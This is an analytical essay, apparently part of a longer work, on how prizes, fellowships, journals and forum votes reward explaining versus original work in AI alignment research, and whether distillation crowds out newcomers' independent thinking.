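A few weeks after Wentworth asked for more distillers in April 2022, a student group at UC Berkeley offered prizes for distillations. A volunteer-built website later paid people to write explanations full-time. In the same two years, other organisations paid much larger sums for original proposals and arguments. The organisers mostly counted entries and winners and didn't test what anyone had learned, so their results are better evidence of who these programmes attracted than of which kind of writing makes better researchers.

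### The Berkeley Distillation Contest

The Berkeley group belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It opened the contest to anyone enrolled at a university and gave entrants about four weeks. According to *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022), the organiser wanted to recruit computer science students who had never heard of alignment, get interested students more involved, and let people test whether the work suited them. Producing useful explanations was the last aim listed, and it was qualified with the word "potentially".

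Entrants had to choose a piece of alignment research that needed a clearer explanation, preferably from a list that included the ELK report, and say which parts they were explaining. They also had to add a new example or application, so a plain summary didn't meet the rules. If the research addressed an unsolved problem, they could propose a further solution, so an ambitious entry could include a good deal of original work. The criteria included originality of insight, depth of understanding, clarity, rigour, concision and accessibility, and the judges could favour entries that combined several sources.

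The interest form drew 165 responses, and 48 people or teams from 26 universities entered. At Berkeley itself, 30 people registered interest but only five entries arrived, perhaps because students were preparing for final exams.

One reader of the announcement worried that a distillation could seem good while containing subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would catch. In the end, all five judges worked on alignment, and two of them scored each entry. Some judges mark more generously than others, so the organiser divided each score by that judge's average. A score of 50 from a judge whose average was 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser then ranked the adjusted scores and added each entry's two ranks, and the lowest totals won. This favoured entries that both judges liked over entries that only one rated very highly, so an entry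 ranked 3rd and 10th would beat one ranked 1st and 15th.

Seventeen entries won money. At the advertised amounts for first and second place, the prizes came to

2,500 + 1,250 + 6 × 500 + 9 × 250 = 9,000 dollars.

The announcement had promised at most $8,750, with five prizes of $500 and ten of $250. The extra $250 probably comes from a mistake the organiser found in the record of the judges' scores, after which one entry received $500.

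The money comes to $187.50 for each of the 48 entries. Distilling Wentworth's post took one person about three days. A student who spent three eight-hour days on an entry could have expected a little under $8 an hour on average, so the money alone was a weak reason to enter.

The organiser spent an estimated 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and other people spent about 70 on judging, advertising and fundraising, for a total of around three hours per entry. The organiser thought this worthwhile if it led even a few more people into AI safety careers, and saw some early signs that it might. Most of the five Berkeley entries (possibly only three) came from students who had never had any contact with the group, and one of these students won $500. A couple of the newcomers later joined summer reading groups or came to social events.

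The evidence that the explanations helped readers is even weaker. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found them helpful, and a couple of other readers said they did too.

### What the winners went on to do

Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won first prize for explaining Wentworth's post on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent that a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second for explaining a paper on universal adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that make an image classifier misclassify almost any picture.

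The organiser asked for feedback from Wentworth, who judged Khoja to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a mentored research training programme in alignment now called MATS. Wentworth was well placed to notice mistakes in an explanation of his own work. The organiser concluded that the contest could identify research talent, at least to some degree. Some other people apparently agreed, since they asked for the winners' details so they could invite them to events. By August, Callum McDougall, apparently the Cambridge student who had won $500, was co-leading a course on distillation.

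These are good results for a contest meant to find people, but they don't show that writing the entries made anyone better at research, because the judges saw what students could do in May without knowing what they could have done in April. Even if nobody learned anything, the best of 48 entrants whose ability followed a bell curve would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and competent judges would have a good chance of picking someone near the top. McDougall's quick move from winning a prize to running a course also suggests that he was already good at this.

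To measure the effect of writing a distillation, the organiser would have needed to test students beforehand, randomly give some of them a different task, and test everyone again. Comparing entrants with people who only registered interest wouldn't isolate that effect, because students who finish an entry are probably more motivated to begin with. Comparing entrants just above and just below the prize line could show how the money and recognition affected people's careers, but it couldn't measure the effect of the writing, because both groups had written a distillation.

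### Paying people to explain full-time

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site about AI risk started by Rob Miles, whose videos Wentworth had given as an example of good distillation. In early 2023, it offered up to five writers three months of full-time work at $2,500 a month, which would have cost $37,500 for a full group. For a 40-hour week, that was about $14 an hour. This is low for technical work, but writers were sure of the pay once they had a place.

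*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* explains that applicants had to do some of the job first, by writing or improving answers on the site. The organisers looked for consistently good work, helpful feedback to other writers and ideas for developing the site. They measured the feedback partly by the stamps that writers could award each other online. This gave the organisers several samples of each person's writing and some evidence of how well that person worked with others, whereas the Berkeley judges usually had one text.

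AISafety.info also gave the writers readers. Someone asked whether two earlier contests for AI safety writing had inspired the fellowship. The person who replied said no, and added that as far as they knew, those contests had no clear outlet for what people wrote. AISafety.info had spent three years building one. It also kept a list of unanswered questions, so fellows didn't have to guess which explanations were missing, as newcomers often must.

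The project announced a second fellowship for July to October 2023, with the same pay and at least five places. It chose fellows mainly through a "write-a-thon", a three-day event in June that it planned with Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons. The best four entries were to receive $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry picked at random would get $200, so beginners unlikely to beat experienced writers still had some chance of a prize.

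The project published a first round-up of new distillations in spring 2023 and gave the site a soft launch on 5 October, three days after the second fellowship was due to end. By then it aimed to cover hundreds of subtopics. Volunteers wrote and edited alongside the fellows, so readers can't tell from the total number of articles how many the $2,500 stipends paid for. The total also doesn't measure how much the fellows learned by writing them.

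The course that McDougall co-led was mainly meant to teach. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a six-week trial for three to five groups, each with a facilitator and three or four learners, or 9 to 20 learners in total. They would spend the first week discussing what makes a distillation valuable and the second studying how successful researchers write. Over the next three weeks, they would work on understanding a source and draft an explanation of it, with comments from the group. In the last week, they would review whether their ideas about good distillation had worked. Wentworth had advised the organisers to rebuild an earlier version of the course from scratch.

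One applicant thought the plan began with too much theory, and suggested that everyone write a short distillation in the first week, get feedback and refine it. The organisers could then also have compared the first attempts with the finished pieces from week five to see whether people had improved, which was not possible in the Berkeley contest.

The InkHaven writing residency, first held in November 2025, lets residents choose what kind of writing to do. One resident struggled to find topics. A list of unanswered questions like the one at AISafety.info would have helped, but it would also have steered them away from the personal views they had come to write down.

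### Prizes for original work

The AI Alignment Prize, which began in 2017, gave 16 awards over four rounds for the best recent work on alignment. By one entrant's count, the last round attracted about 30 fewer submissions than the first. One of the organisers thought the novelty had worn off and that the prize offered too little money and prestige.

The entrant suspected that newcomers had tried the first round and then been put off by the polish of the winning work. He had felt the same way in the second round, before winning the third with a proposal called whitelisting, which limits an AI system to causing approved kinds of change. He was then a student working on molecule design, and he developed the idea over a few months, working roughly 5 to 10 hours a week. A follow-up essay dealt with the objection that such a system might try to stop other people from changing anything. It took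 about 13 hours, with 5 spent solving the problem, 3 formalising the answer and 5 on presentation. The distiller of Wentworth's post had spent a much larger share of the time on presentation. These are only two cases, but they suggest that presenting one's own idea need not take long when the idea is small and the writer already understands it.

Several readers complained that the prize mostly rewarded people who would have done the work anyway. One thought that every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. The winner who proposed whitelisting was a partial exception. Another researcher said that without the prize, an essay that set out a whole research agenda would probably have come much later or not at all. Others defended the prize, arguing that a contest can't change people's plans within a few months because researchers take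 on long projects only if they trust that there will still be a reward when they finish.

By the end of this discussion, the organiser had changed his mind and decided that beginners need gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes competition. He suggested a flat payment for studying and mentoring, similar to what AISafety.info later offered its fellows. But more money wouldn't necessarily produce more mentors. Several people pointed out that senior researchers' time was already the scarcest resource in the field.

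A reader of the Berkeley announcement similarly proposed paying about $200 for every entry of reasonable quality. The organiser couldn't think of a standard that would be clear in advance without pushing everyone towards the same kind of text. Asking for a thousand words on two papers, for example, might lose an excellent longer piece on one paper.

The ELK prize had a clearer standard, because each proposal had to survive all the counterexamples in the report. In its first assessment, in early 2022, the Alignment Research Center considered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. Karnofsky would have received $15,000 for his proposals, but he was on the center's board. According to its final results, the center received 197 proposals in total and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions.

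The contest was an expensive way to collect new ideas, because the center had already considered most of the approaches people sent in. But it also got many people to work on the problem and showed the center who was good at it. The center also did some distilling itself, because it had to summarise the proposals and explain where they failed.

One winner's experience shows how hard it can be to say whose idea an original proposal is. He estimated that he would have been only half as likely to think of his proposal if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and asked the center to give Viteri a share. To work out how much, he used the Shapley value, which divides a reward by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined in. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, because his comment alone isn't the proposal. If he comes second, he raises the chance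 of the proposal from 0.5 to 1. His share is therefore

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The winner believed the center had moved a quarter of the prize to Viteri, who later won another prize for a full proposal. A distiller whose explanation led someone to a new idea could in principle earn a share by the same calculation, but only if that person remembered the explanation and was as generous as the winner.

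### Paying for disagreement

In March 2023, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 entries. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that six won prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000. Outside the contest, the funder also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk that it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

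One first-prize entry argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI, aligned or not, within thirty years. The other argued that evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. Judging by their titles, most of the other winning entries also argued that the danger was smaller or less certain than people worried about AI tend to believe. A distillation contest would have been very unlikely to collect these challenges, because it asks entrants to explain other people's research.

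The judges rewarded some arguments they didn't endorse. Schukraft writes that they sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, as a clear argument is easier for other people to answer. He also says that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Losing is therefore weak evidence that a beginner's entry was bad, especially since there were only six prizes for 135 entries. One winner, Michael Cohen, later revised his entry with Marcus Hutter as co-author. The announcement names the arguments the judges valued but doesn't give the funder's forecasts before and after the contest, so it is harder to tell whether the entries changed the funder's own estimates.

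### Why the sums are hard to compare

| Contest | What entrants wrote | Entries | Money paid | Largest prize | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Distillation Contest | An explanation with a new example or application | 48 | $9,000 | $2,500 | $188 |
| ELK prize | A training strategy that survives known counterexamples | 197 | $274,000 | $20,000 | $1,391 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | An argument about the timing or danger of advanced AI | 135 | $225,000 | $50,000 | $1,667 |

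The Worldviews Contest paid almost nine times as much per entry as the Berkeley contest. The three organisers wanted different things, so this gap doesn't show that funders value an argument nine times as highly as an explanation. The Berkeley group mainly wanted to meet students, and a small prize was enough to interest some of them. The Alignment Research Center wanted progress on ELK. Open Philanthropy wanted to make better decisions about its grants, and it had recommended $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute alone. Even a 4% improvement in how it used a sum of that size would be worth more than the $225,000 it spent on contest prizes.

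The entrants also differed. Only students could compete at Berkeley, and the organiser intended the contest mainly for undergraduates. A student might spend three days on a distillation, whereas some Worldviews entries were long research papers. Nobody can convert the averages in the table into hourly pay without knowing how long people worked on all 380 entries.

The amount of work a prize causes may also differ from the amount it rewards. If a $10,000 contest attracts 20 good essays, 15 of which would have appeared anyway, it costs $500 per essay but $2,000 for each essay it caused. The complaints about the AI Alignment Prize suggest that this difference matters most for contests won by established researchers. Many of the Berkeley entrants would probably never have written a distillation without the contest, so it may have caused a larger share of the writing it paid for, even if much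 of that writing was less useful.

### How readers judged the wave of distillations

By May 2024, Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, had commented on *Call For Distillers* that a wave of distillation projects had followed the call, though he wasn't sure how much of it the call had caused. He thought some of the results were great, but many seemed "kinda meh", and he had started to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title (*All of Raemon's Comments + Replies*).

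His explanation was that good distillation takes a lot of skill, while many of the people doing it were beginners explaining something in order to understand it. He thought this was a reasonable way to learn, and believed he had recommended it himself, but it made good distillations harder to find. He also pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers who would invest in the skill, but contests and training programmes had mostly produced distillations.

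The number of good explanations can rise even while average quality falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field gets 10 distillations a year and 5 are good. After a wave of contests it gets 60, of which 12 are good. The number of good ones has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 50% to 20%. If readers respond by ignoring anything labelled a distillation, they may read fewer good ones than before. In Olah and Carter's terms, the beginners have reduced poor exposition but added noise.

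Raemon was describing only his own reactions as a reader, and he didn't compare the distillations with beginners' original arguments, which may be just as uneven. But the pattern he describes fits Wentworth's complaint about thin distillations, and it fits the Berkeley contest, which was designed to attract students with no experience of the field.

One way to reduce the noise is to help readers find the good texts. The Berkeley judges did this when they picked 17 winners from 48 entries. LessWrong does this across its site by inviting people to review and vote on posts at least a year old. According to *Voting results for the 2022 review*, it gave 31 of 227 reviews prizes of $50 to $200, with a total face value of $2,900. These prizes reward critique, and reviewers who explain why an old explanation fails could help both the explanation's author and its readers.

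Funders could also pay a few people who already explain well instead of rewarding large numbers of beginners. In a comment on *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, Wentworth argues that great explainers should be unusually easy to identify, because their work is public and even people who know less about the subject can judge whether it makes sense. He names the illusion of transparency as the main trap here too, this time in readers, who can think they understand an explanation when they don't. The reader of the Berkeley announcement had nearly the same worry about subtle misunderstandings, which is a reason to have a specialist check the text as well.

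It would still be necessary to decide which research deserves an explanation. Wentworth declined to offer bounties for distillations of his own posts, partly because of the administrative work, and observed that everyone except him was the audience for them. One commenter on his call suggested letting that audience decide through quadratic funding. Each researcher promises some money for an explanation they want, and a central fund raises the payment to the square of the sum of the square roots of those promises:

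payment = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If 25 researchers promise $4 each, the payment is (25 × 2)² = $2,500, of which the fund provides $2,400. If one enthusiast promises $100, the payment is $100 and the fund adds nothing. The scheme would direct money to research that many people are struggling to understand, but somebody would still have to find a writer who could explain it.

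## Which kind of writing earns credit, attention and jobs?

Prizes and short fellowships pay for one text or a few months of work, but Olah and Carter thought distillers needed more lasting support. In *Research Debt*, they write that an aspiring distiller has no career path, nowhere to learn the craft and no role models. They think this is because other people don't see the work as a real research contribution. Olah had received a lot of informal support for his own explanations, but thought it was too unreliable and too little advertised for others to build a career on.

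They also considered whether researchers explain so little out of bad motives, such as wanting dull results to look difficult or wanting to stop competitors from catching up. In their experience, such motives don't much influence good researchers, who gain more by pursuing new results than by explaining the ones they have.

Writing as colah (2017), Olah said that people had read the articles on his blog more than two million times, and that university courses around the world used some of them as standard references. He was explaining why he would stop posting most of his work there and become co-editor of *Distill*, a new journal meant to turn that kind of attention into formal credit.

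### A journal for explanations

Google Research's launch announcement for *Distill* argued that many significant contributions don't count as "real academic contributions" because no venue will publish them. The founders therefore set up a journal, a prize and tools for making interactive articles. Distill offered authors peer review, a listing in Google Scholar and a neutral place to publish together, since outside contributors may get less credit for an article on somebody else's website. The Distill Prize was to award $10,000 for outstanding explanations, wherever they had appeared. Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy contributed $125,000, enough for twelve prizes.

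By August 2018, Distill (2018) had reached more than a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations each. That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, though the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a small journal can more easily publish mostly influential papers.

Three years later the editors suspended the journal, and it has not resumed. They had expected that publishing explanations in a journal would earn authors the usual academic rewards, but in their closing notice, Distill (2021), they say they no longer believe this. More liberal institutions seemed to take good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in a journal didn't change the view of more conservative ones. The editors also concluded that the enormous amount of work each article took and the shortage of people with both scientific and design skills were bigger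 obstacles than the lack of a venue.

The editors had trouble getting credit for their work too. They were volunteers, and on some early articles they spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and the writing, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. Some authors offered to make them co-authors. This would have rewarded the work but created a conflict of interest, since editors decide whether to accept an article. When editors published their own articles, critics said the journal existed to promote them, so the editors held back several pieces they thought readers would have valued.

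The notice gives no figures on what *Distill* authors did next, so its conclusion about institutions rests on the impressions of a few exhausted insiders. But they had founded the journal on the opposite belief and had good reason to hope it was true. Their experience suggests that Olah and Carter were right that explanations get little formal credit, but too optimistic about how easily a journal could change that.

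### Points and comments

Alignment researchers depend less on journals than most academics do. Many publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote on posts. The scores roughly show how much attention a post attracted.

One explanation scored higher on LessWrong than the original work it explained. Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets are a mathematical framework for inferring which variables come earlier in time from how they depend on each other. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) explains the framework with drawings and short exercises. A member of the site's team liked both and curated the post, which made it more prominent. The table compares it with Garrabrant's original and adds posts related to ELK. The scores come from LessWrong's lists of posts on *Finite Factored Sets* in July 2026 and on ELK in June 2026.

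| Post on LessWrong | Published | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's original | May 2021 | 157 | 97 |
| Wache's explanation of it | December 2022 | 189 | 35 |
| The ELK report | December 2021 | 230 | 90 |
| Hobbhahn's summary of it | June 2022 | 70 | 2 |
| Fabien Roger's distillation of ELK | September 2022 | 7 | 0 |
| Roger's assessment of a method for finding out what a language model knows | March 2023 | 166 | 17 |
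| Rubi Hudson's distillation of Abram Demski's thoughts on ELK | July 2022 | 19 | 8 |
| Hudson's own post about ELK, published the same day | July 2022 | 11 | 4 |

Eight posts can only illustrate what sometimes happens. Scores also depend on how well known the author is, how many people were visiting the site that month and whether a moderator promoted the post. Roger's two posts came out six months apart and dealt with different work, so the large gap in their scores doesn't show that readers prefer criticism to explanation. Hudson's two posts make a better comparison because they came out on the same date, and the distillation scored slightly higher.

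Established researchers also wrote the originals, and a beginner can't expect to match them with either kind of writing. A more useful comparison is between explanations and other people's attempts to solve the same problem. On the list of posts about ELK, the problem set out by Christiano and colleagues, six are titled as a distillation, introduction or explanation. They scored 70, 22, 19, 7, 5 and 1, with a median of 13. Five are labelled ELK proposals or submissions, and scored 31, 21, 10, 8 and 6, with a median of 10. Most posts of either kind got little attention. *Call For Distillers* had 209 points in May 2026, according to *Distillation and Pedagogy*, more than any explanation in the table.

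The difference in comments is larger. Wache's explanation got more points than Garrabrant's post but about a third as many comments. The Alignment Forum's list of posts on *Finite Factored Sets* gives separate totals. In May 2026, the two had almost the same score there, 56 and 54, but the explanation had 2 comments and the original 70. Readers may have little to add to a clear explanation, whereas a new claim gives them something to dispute. This matters to a beginner writing partly to get criticism, though most of the ELK proposals also got few comments.

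The highest-scoring post on the ELK list, with 244 points, was a researcher's explanation of how his own paper fitted into a broader plan for alignment. A post that only linked to the paper had received 45 points the day before. Explaining your own research can evidently attract a lot of attention, but only people who have already done research can write this kind of post.

### Who gains when experts review a field

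Much more data exists on academic review articles, which summarise and connect the research on a topic. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) used about 5.9 million articles from 1990 to 2016 to study what happened to papers after a review cited them. They counted only reviews in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to write them.

McMahan and McFarland estimated the normal rise and fall of each paper's citations and looked for a break after the review. They also controlled for how often papers on similar subjects appeared in reviews. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because most papers get fewer citations as they age and reviewers tend to pick papers that are already attracting interest.

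For a baseline paper, the first review led to about 11% fewer citations in every later year. Among the papers that reviews cited, the median effect was a fall of nearly 40% in citations for each review. Around 30% of these papers gained citations, but fewer than 4% more than doubled them.

Later authors typically cited the review instead of the papers it covered. The review and a few papers that connected separate groups of research benefited most, and the topic as a whole got more attention. In science at large, then, people who explain others' work can earn credit, some of which would otherwise have gone to the original authors. McMahan adds on the LSE Impact Blog that reviews shape a new subfield according to their authors' perspectives and could reinforce existing barriers, such as those based on gender or race.

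This is weak evidence about beginners. Annual Reviews invites authors because they are already prominent, so they earned their reputations in some other way before writing the review. A review also covers many papers, so people can cite it instead of citing each one. Someone building on the ELK report would probably still cite the report, however good Hobbhahn's summary was. A beginner's summary of a dozen ELK proposals would be closer to a review.

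Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that in fields where researchers publish many papers each year, authors have trouble getting published, read and cited unless they refer to work that is already widely cited. A newcomer can make that connection by explaining a well-known report or by criticising one. Roger's successful post assessed a method that other people on the forum were already discussing. Alignment is much smaller than the fields where this effect is strongest, but a newcomer whose original work is unrelated to anything familiar may find few readers there too.

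### Where people can publish

In late 2025, both kinds of writing became harder to publish without prior approval. On 31 October, arXiv, the preprint server where many machine-learning researchers post papers before peer review, changed its practice for computer science. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), it now considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance, and that arXiv made the change because it was receiving a large number of such papers, many of them AI-generated. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint about papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

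A review article is the academic counterpart of a distillation, and a position paper is an original argument, so arXiv's change affects both kinds of writing. Researchers can still post a new experiment or proof there before peer review. For a newcomer who has neither, the choice between explaining and arguing no longer makes much difference on arXiv.

Beginners can still look for a journal or conference. *ACM Computing Surveys* publishes reviews, and the conferences ICML and NeurIPS have run separate tracks for position papers. But beginners now have to get such papers through peer review before posting them on arXiv, whereas they could once post them while still looking for a publisher. Some universities also host these papers. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invites Stanford authors to deposit their reviews and position papers, which immediately get a permanent identifier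 that others can cite.

SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, went further and turned away papers on AI topics, including theories about the future of AI, for about three months from November 2025. Its director writes that this was to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026). It still accepted some empirical research about AI in society, case by case, so here too authors with data had a better chance than those with only an argument.

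Anyone can still publish on a personal website. In 2021, the editors of *Distill* expected most articles like theirs to appear on such sites or on a preprint server built for them. But a personal website doesn't bring a beginner any readers, which is one reason so many newcomers in alignment start on LessWrong.

LessWrong's moderators have restricted AI-written text since March 2025, according to Gwern in *LLM acceptable use policy*. The original *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could get help from a model if they spent at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post.

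By March 2026, the moderators had replaced this with the stricter rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put AI text in labelled blocks, and this also applies to human text that a model has substantially revised and model text that a person has edited. They can still use a model for research or light corrections, as long as they write the sentences themselves. Software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing, and a newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it is mostly labelled blocks.

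The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as evidence of what its author thinks. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, "a model wrote that sentence" is a poor answer. This reason applies most clearly to posts that argue for a view. One moderator cared more about people vouching that what they post is worth reading, which matters just as much for a distillation.

Nanda objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his popular posts, including his guide for beginners. He dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. The moderators replied that they had no problem with those posts and that light editing of dictated text didn't need a label. They were less willing to trust authors in general to judge how much a model had changed their meaning, and said that even users with high scores often got this wrong.

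### Getting noticed

Explanations may get little formal credit, but they can still help someone early in a career. In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth calls distillation "a very legible job", meaning that other people can easily see what the distiller has done. This helps with grant applications. The moderator who curated the call often gave people the same message and wanted to establish distilling as a way to start contributing to alignment. The moderator suggested beginning by expanding LessWrong's reference pages on AI.

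An assessor can check a distillation against its source. To judge an original proposal, the assessor may have to invent a new counterexample, as happened with Marks's ELK entry, and few funders can do that for every applicant.

However, a commenter on *How to get people to produce more great exposition* pointed out that a writer can produce something very popular but misleading, or something that experts admire and beginners misunderstand. If most forum voters don't know the subject, they reward popular but misleading writing with points. A popular distillation would be better evidence of an applicant's ability if the original author had also approved it.

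The link between distilling and getting a place on a programme is clearest for MATS in 2022. Raemon recalls that the programme included distillation in its activities. In July of that year, one person posted a distillation of Evan Hubinger's work with "for SERI MATS" in the title. Wache's explanation also has the forum's MATS tag. So explanatory writing was part of the programme, but these cases don't show that it helped anyone get in, let alone that it would today. They also don't show how a laboratory in 2026 would compare a good explanation with a small experiment.

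A written sample has probably become less informative since then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of applicants are strong, and that 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the others can produce a good distillation. Among those who send one in, the proportion who are strong is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40%.

Now suppose language models allow 90% of strong applicants and 50% of the others to send something equally good. The proportion falls to

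0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 17%.

Written arguments lose value in the same way. One commenter on LessWrong's new rules described writing something yourself as a "proof-of-work" that AI greatly weakens. An assessor could recover some of the lost information by asking the applicant to explain a difficult step or answer an objection in conversation. Applicants who have worked through the source or argument themselves should find this easier.

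### Why good distillers move into research

Some of the best-known distillers in alignment, such as Mark Xu, later did research, and Wentworth expected many others to do the same. Olah went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic. Many of the people behind *Distill* started the company, according to Dynamically Typed's *ML Research links*.

Status may well have played a part in their move to research. The commenter who distinguished popular explanations from accurate ones also thought that simplifying a difficult subject can feel disrespectful to it, and that some people find it painful to watch others learn in an hour what took them years. But the examples have other explanations. Xu apparently distilled to prepare for research, so he wasn't giving up a career as a distiller. The editors of *Distill* were researchers who volunteered to explain things on top of their regular jobs.

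Pay and job security could produce the same pattern even if everyone respected distillers. Olah and Carter say many people want to distil but can't find support. The AISafety.info fellowships lasted about three months, and someone who needs a salary after that may take a research job whatever they think of its status. Olah and Carter also say distillation requires as much creativity and understanding as research. If so, the best distillers are the most likely to be able to get research jobs.

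Not everyone moves. Rob Miles makes his videos for a broader public than Wentworth had in mind, and that audience can support an explainer in ways a few hundred researchers can't. Somebody who wants to spend years explaining technical papers to other specialists still needs an employer or funder to pay for it.

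## Does explaining others' work crowd out independent thinking?

Raemon thought that distilling was a reasonable way for beginners to learn, but that they could get so used to other people's ideas that they stopped looking for their own. *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023), a collection of resources for people in their first two years of alignment research, quotes the researcher Abram Demski, who hopes newcomers will help to solve the problem, "not just follow directions or read what's already been written".

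Explaining others' work might crowd out independent thinking by taking up time, narrowing how people see a problem, or teaching them to defer to respected researchers.

### What the claim requires

Explaining crowds out independent thinking only if the person would otherwise have done some. Suppose a newcomer spends six hours a week on a distillation for eight weeks. Without it, they would have spent two of those hours on their own questions and four reading forum posts. The distillation has then cost them 16 hours of independent thinking, not 48. If they understand the field better afterwards and so spend one more hour a week on their own questions for a year, they gain 52 hours and come out ahead. The quantity to estimate is therefore

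crowding out = independent work without the distillation − independent work with it,

over a period long enough to include the later effects. The quality of the work matters as well as the hours.

Nobody can observe how much independent thinking a person would have done if they hadn't studied other people's arguments, but some people describe what they were doing before they started. Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, the Finnish data scientist who studied AI safety without forming a view on it, had previously spent a couple of years finding reasons not to look into it. She told herself that she wasn't talented enough to work on it, and that "AI" must mean something different to people in AI safety than it did in her job. Then she decided that other dangers, such as a disease escaping from a laboratory, were more likely, until she noticed that she believed in such risks only in fields she knew nothing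 about. Her reading and summarising seem to have replaced avoidance more than independent thinking.

### Hours spent on presentation

The distiller of Wentworth's post worked for about three days, mostly on presentation. That took little time from the distiller's own questions, and someone who does this once can return to their own work the following week. The AISafety.info fellowships took three months of full-time work, so they could displace much more independent thinking, especially for a writer who already had a research question in mind. The Berkeley contest probably displaced less, since students new to alignment would presumably have spent the time on coursework or exams.

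Other kinds of preparation can take much longer than distillation. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner recalls studying analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt he was in debt until he knew as much as the thinkers he admired. A piece in Orpheus16's collection warns newcomers that working through long lists of recommended mathematics normally takes years, and claims that they could get near the frontier of alignment research in six months to a year. The objection that distillation takes too much time applies more strongly to this kind of catching up.

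Newcomers who go straight to their own ideas also tend to arrive at the same ones. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2022) responds to the suggestion that funders should pay almost everyone who wants to try alignment research. The suggestion assumes that funders would be making many unrelated bets, but he says they are related in practice. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some way of training an AI to help align AI, such as having one system interpret another or point out problems in its plans.

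Suppose 100 of these newcomers each spend 40 hours on their first idea. If Wentworth is right, they spend 3,000 of the 4,000 hours on variations of one theme. A newcomer who had first explained an existing discussion of that theme could at least have started from the known difficulties. Nicholas Kross, a commenter on the post, says that talking with somebody who imitated Wentworth's objections helped him give up his bad ideas and study the main problems in more depth.

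However, Evan Hubinger replied that these were reasonable directions, not bad ideas, and that the only problem was that each was a whole research topic and not yet a plan. Later work supports his view. By August 2026, researchers were publishing studies of AI systems that do alignment research, though this doesn't show that such systems can solve the hardest problems. Learning the standard objection to an idea saves time only when the objection is right, and a newcomer who dropped the idea of using AI for alignment research after reading the post in 2022 would have abandoned a topic that the field now takes seriously.

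### Thinking in the author's terms

A distiller spends days thinking in somebody else's terms. Someone who explains the ELK report gets used to a predictor, a reporter, and two ways the reporter might answer, and may afterwards find it hard to think of an approach without a reporter. Another warning in Orpheus16's collection is that many people come up with some kinds of new ideas more easily before they have read all the literature, because other people's frames are hard to ignore later.

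Researchers who study design call a similar effect fixation. In the 1991 study that introduced the term, Jansson and Smith asked designers for ideas for products such as a car-mounted bicycle rack and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some of the designers also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults, such as features that contradicted the brief. These designers tended to repeat the faults, even when their instructions told them to avoid particular ones. In 1993, Smith, Ward and Schumacher found that people who saw examples before inventing imaginary creatures gave their own creatures more of the features that the examples shared.

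In *Following the wrong footsteps*, Chrysikou and Weisberg analysed 176 records of what people said aloud while solving a design problem, then tested another 60 people who worked silently. In both experiments, people consulted the instructions but tended to follow the examples, including their inappropriate parts. Unlike Jansson and Smith, Chrysikou and Weisberg found that instructions designed to counter this effect could reduce it.

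*Fixation effects*, by Purcell and colleagues, reports that attempts to repeat the 1991 result had largely failed, and that some apparent fixation was closely related to how familiar people already were with existing designs. Purcell and colleagues then chose a problem that let them control for familiarity, and found clear fixation when both the designers' discipline and the picture matched those in the original study. If fixation depends on the picture and the viewers' training, we can't safely assume that it happens to people who read alignment research.

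It is also easy to mistake a feature that designers would have included anyway for a sign of fixation. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of 16 mechanical engineering students, raises in its full title the question of whether the effect is unconscious conformity or a product of sampling probability. Suppose 50% of designers who see an example include a certain feature, and 40% of designers who see no example include it too. The example can then explain at most 10 percentage points of the 50%.

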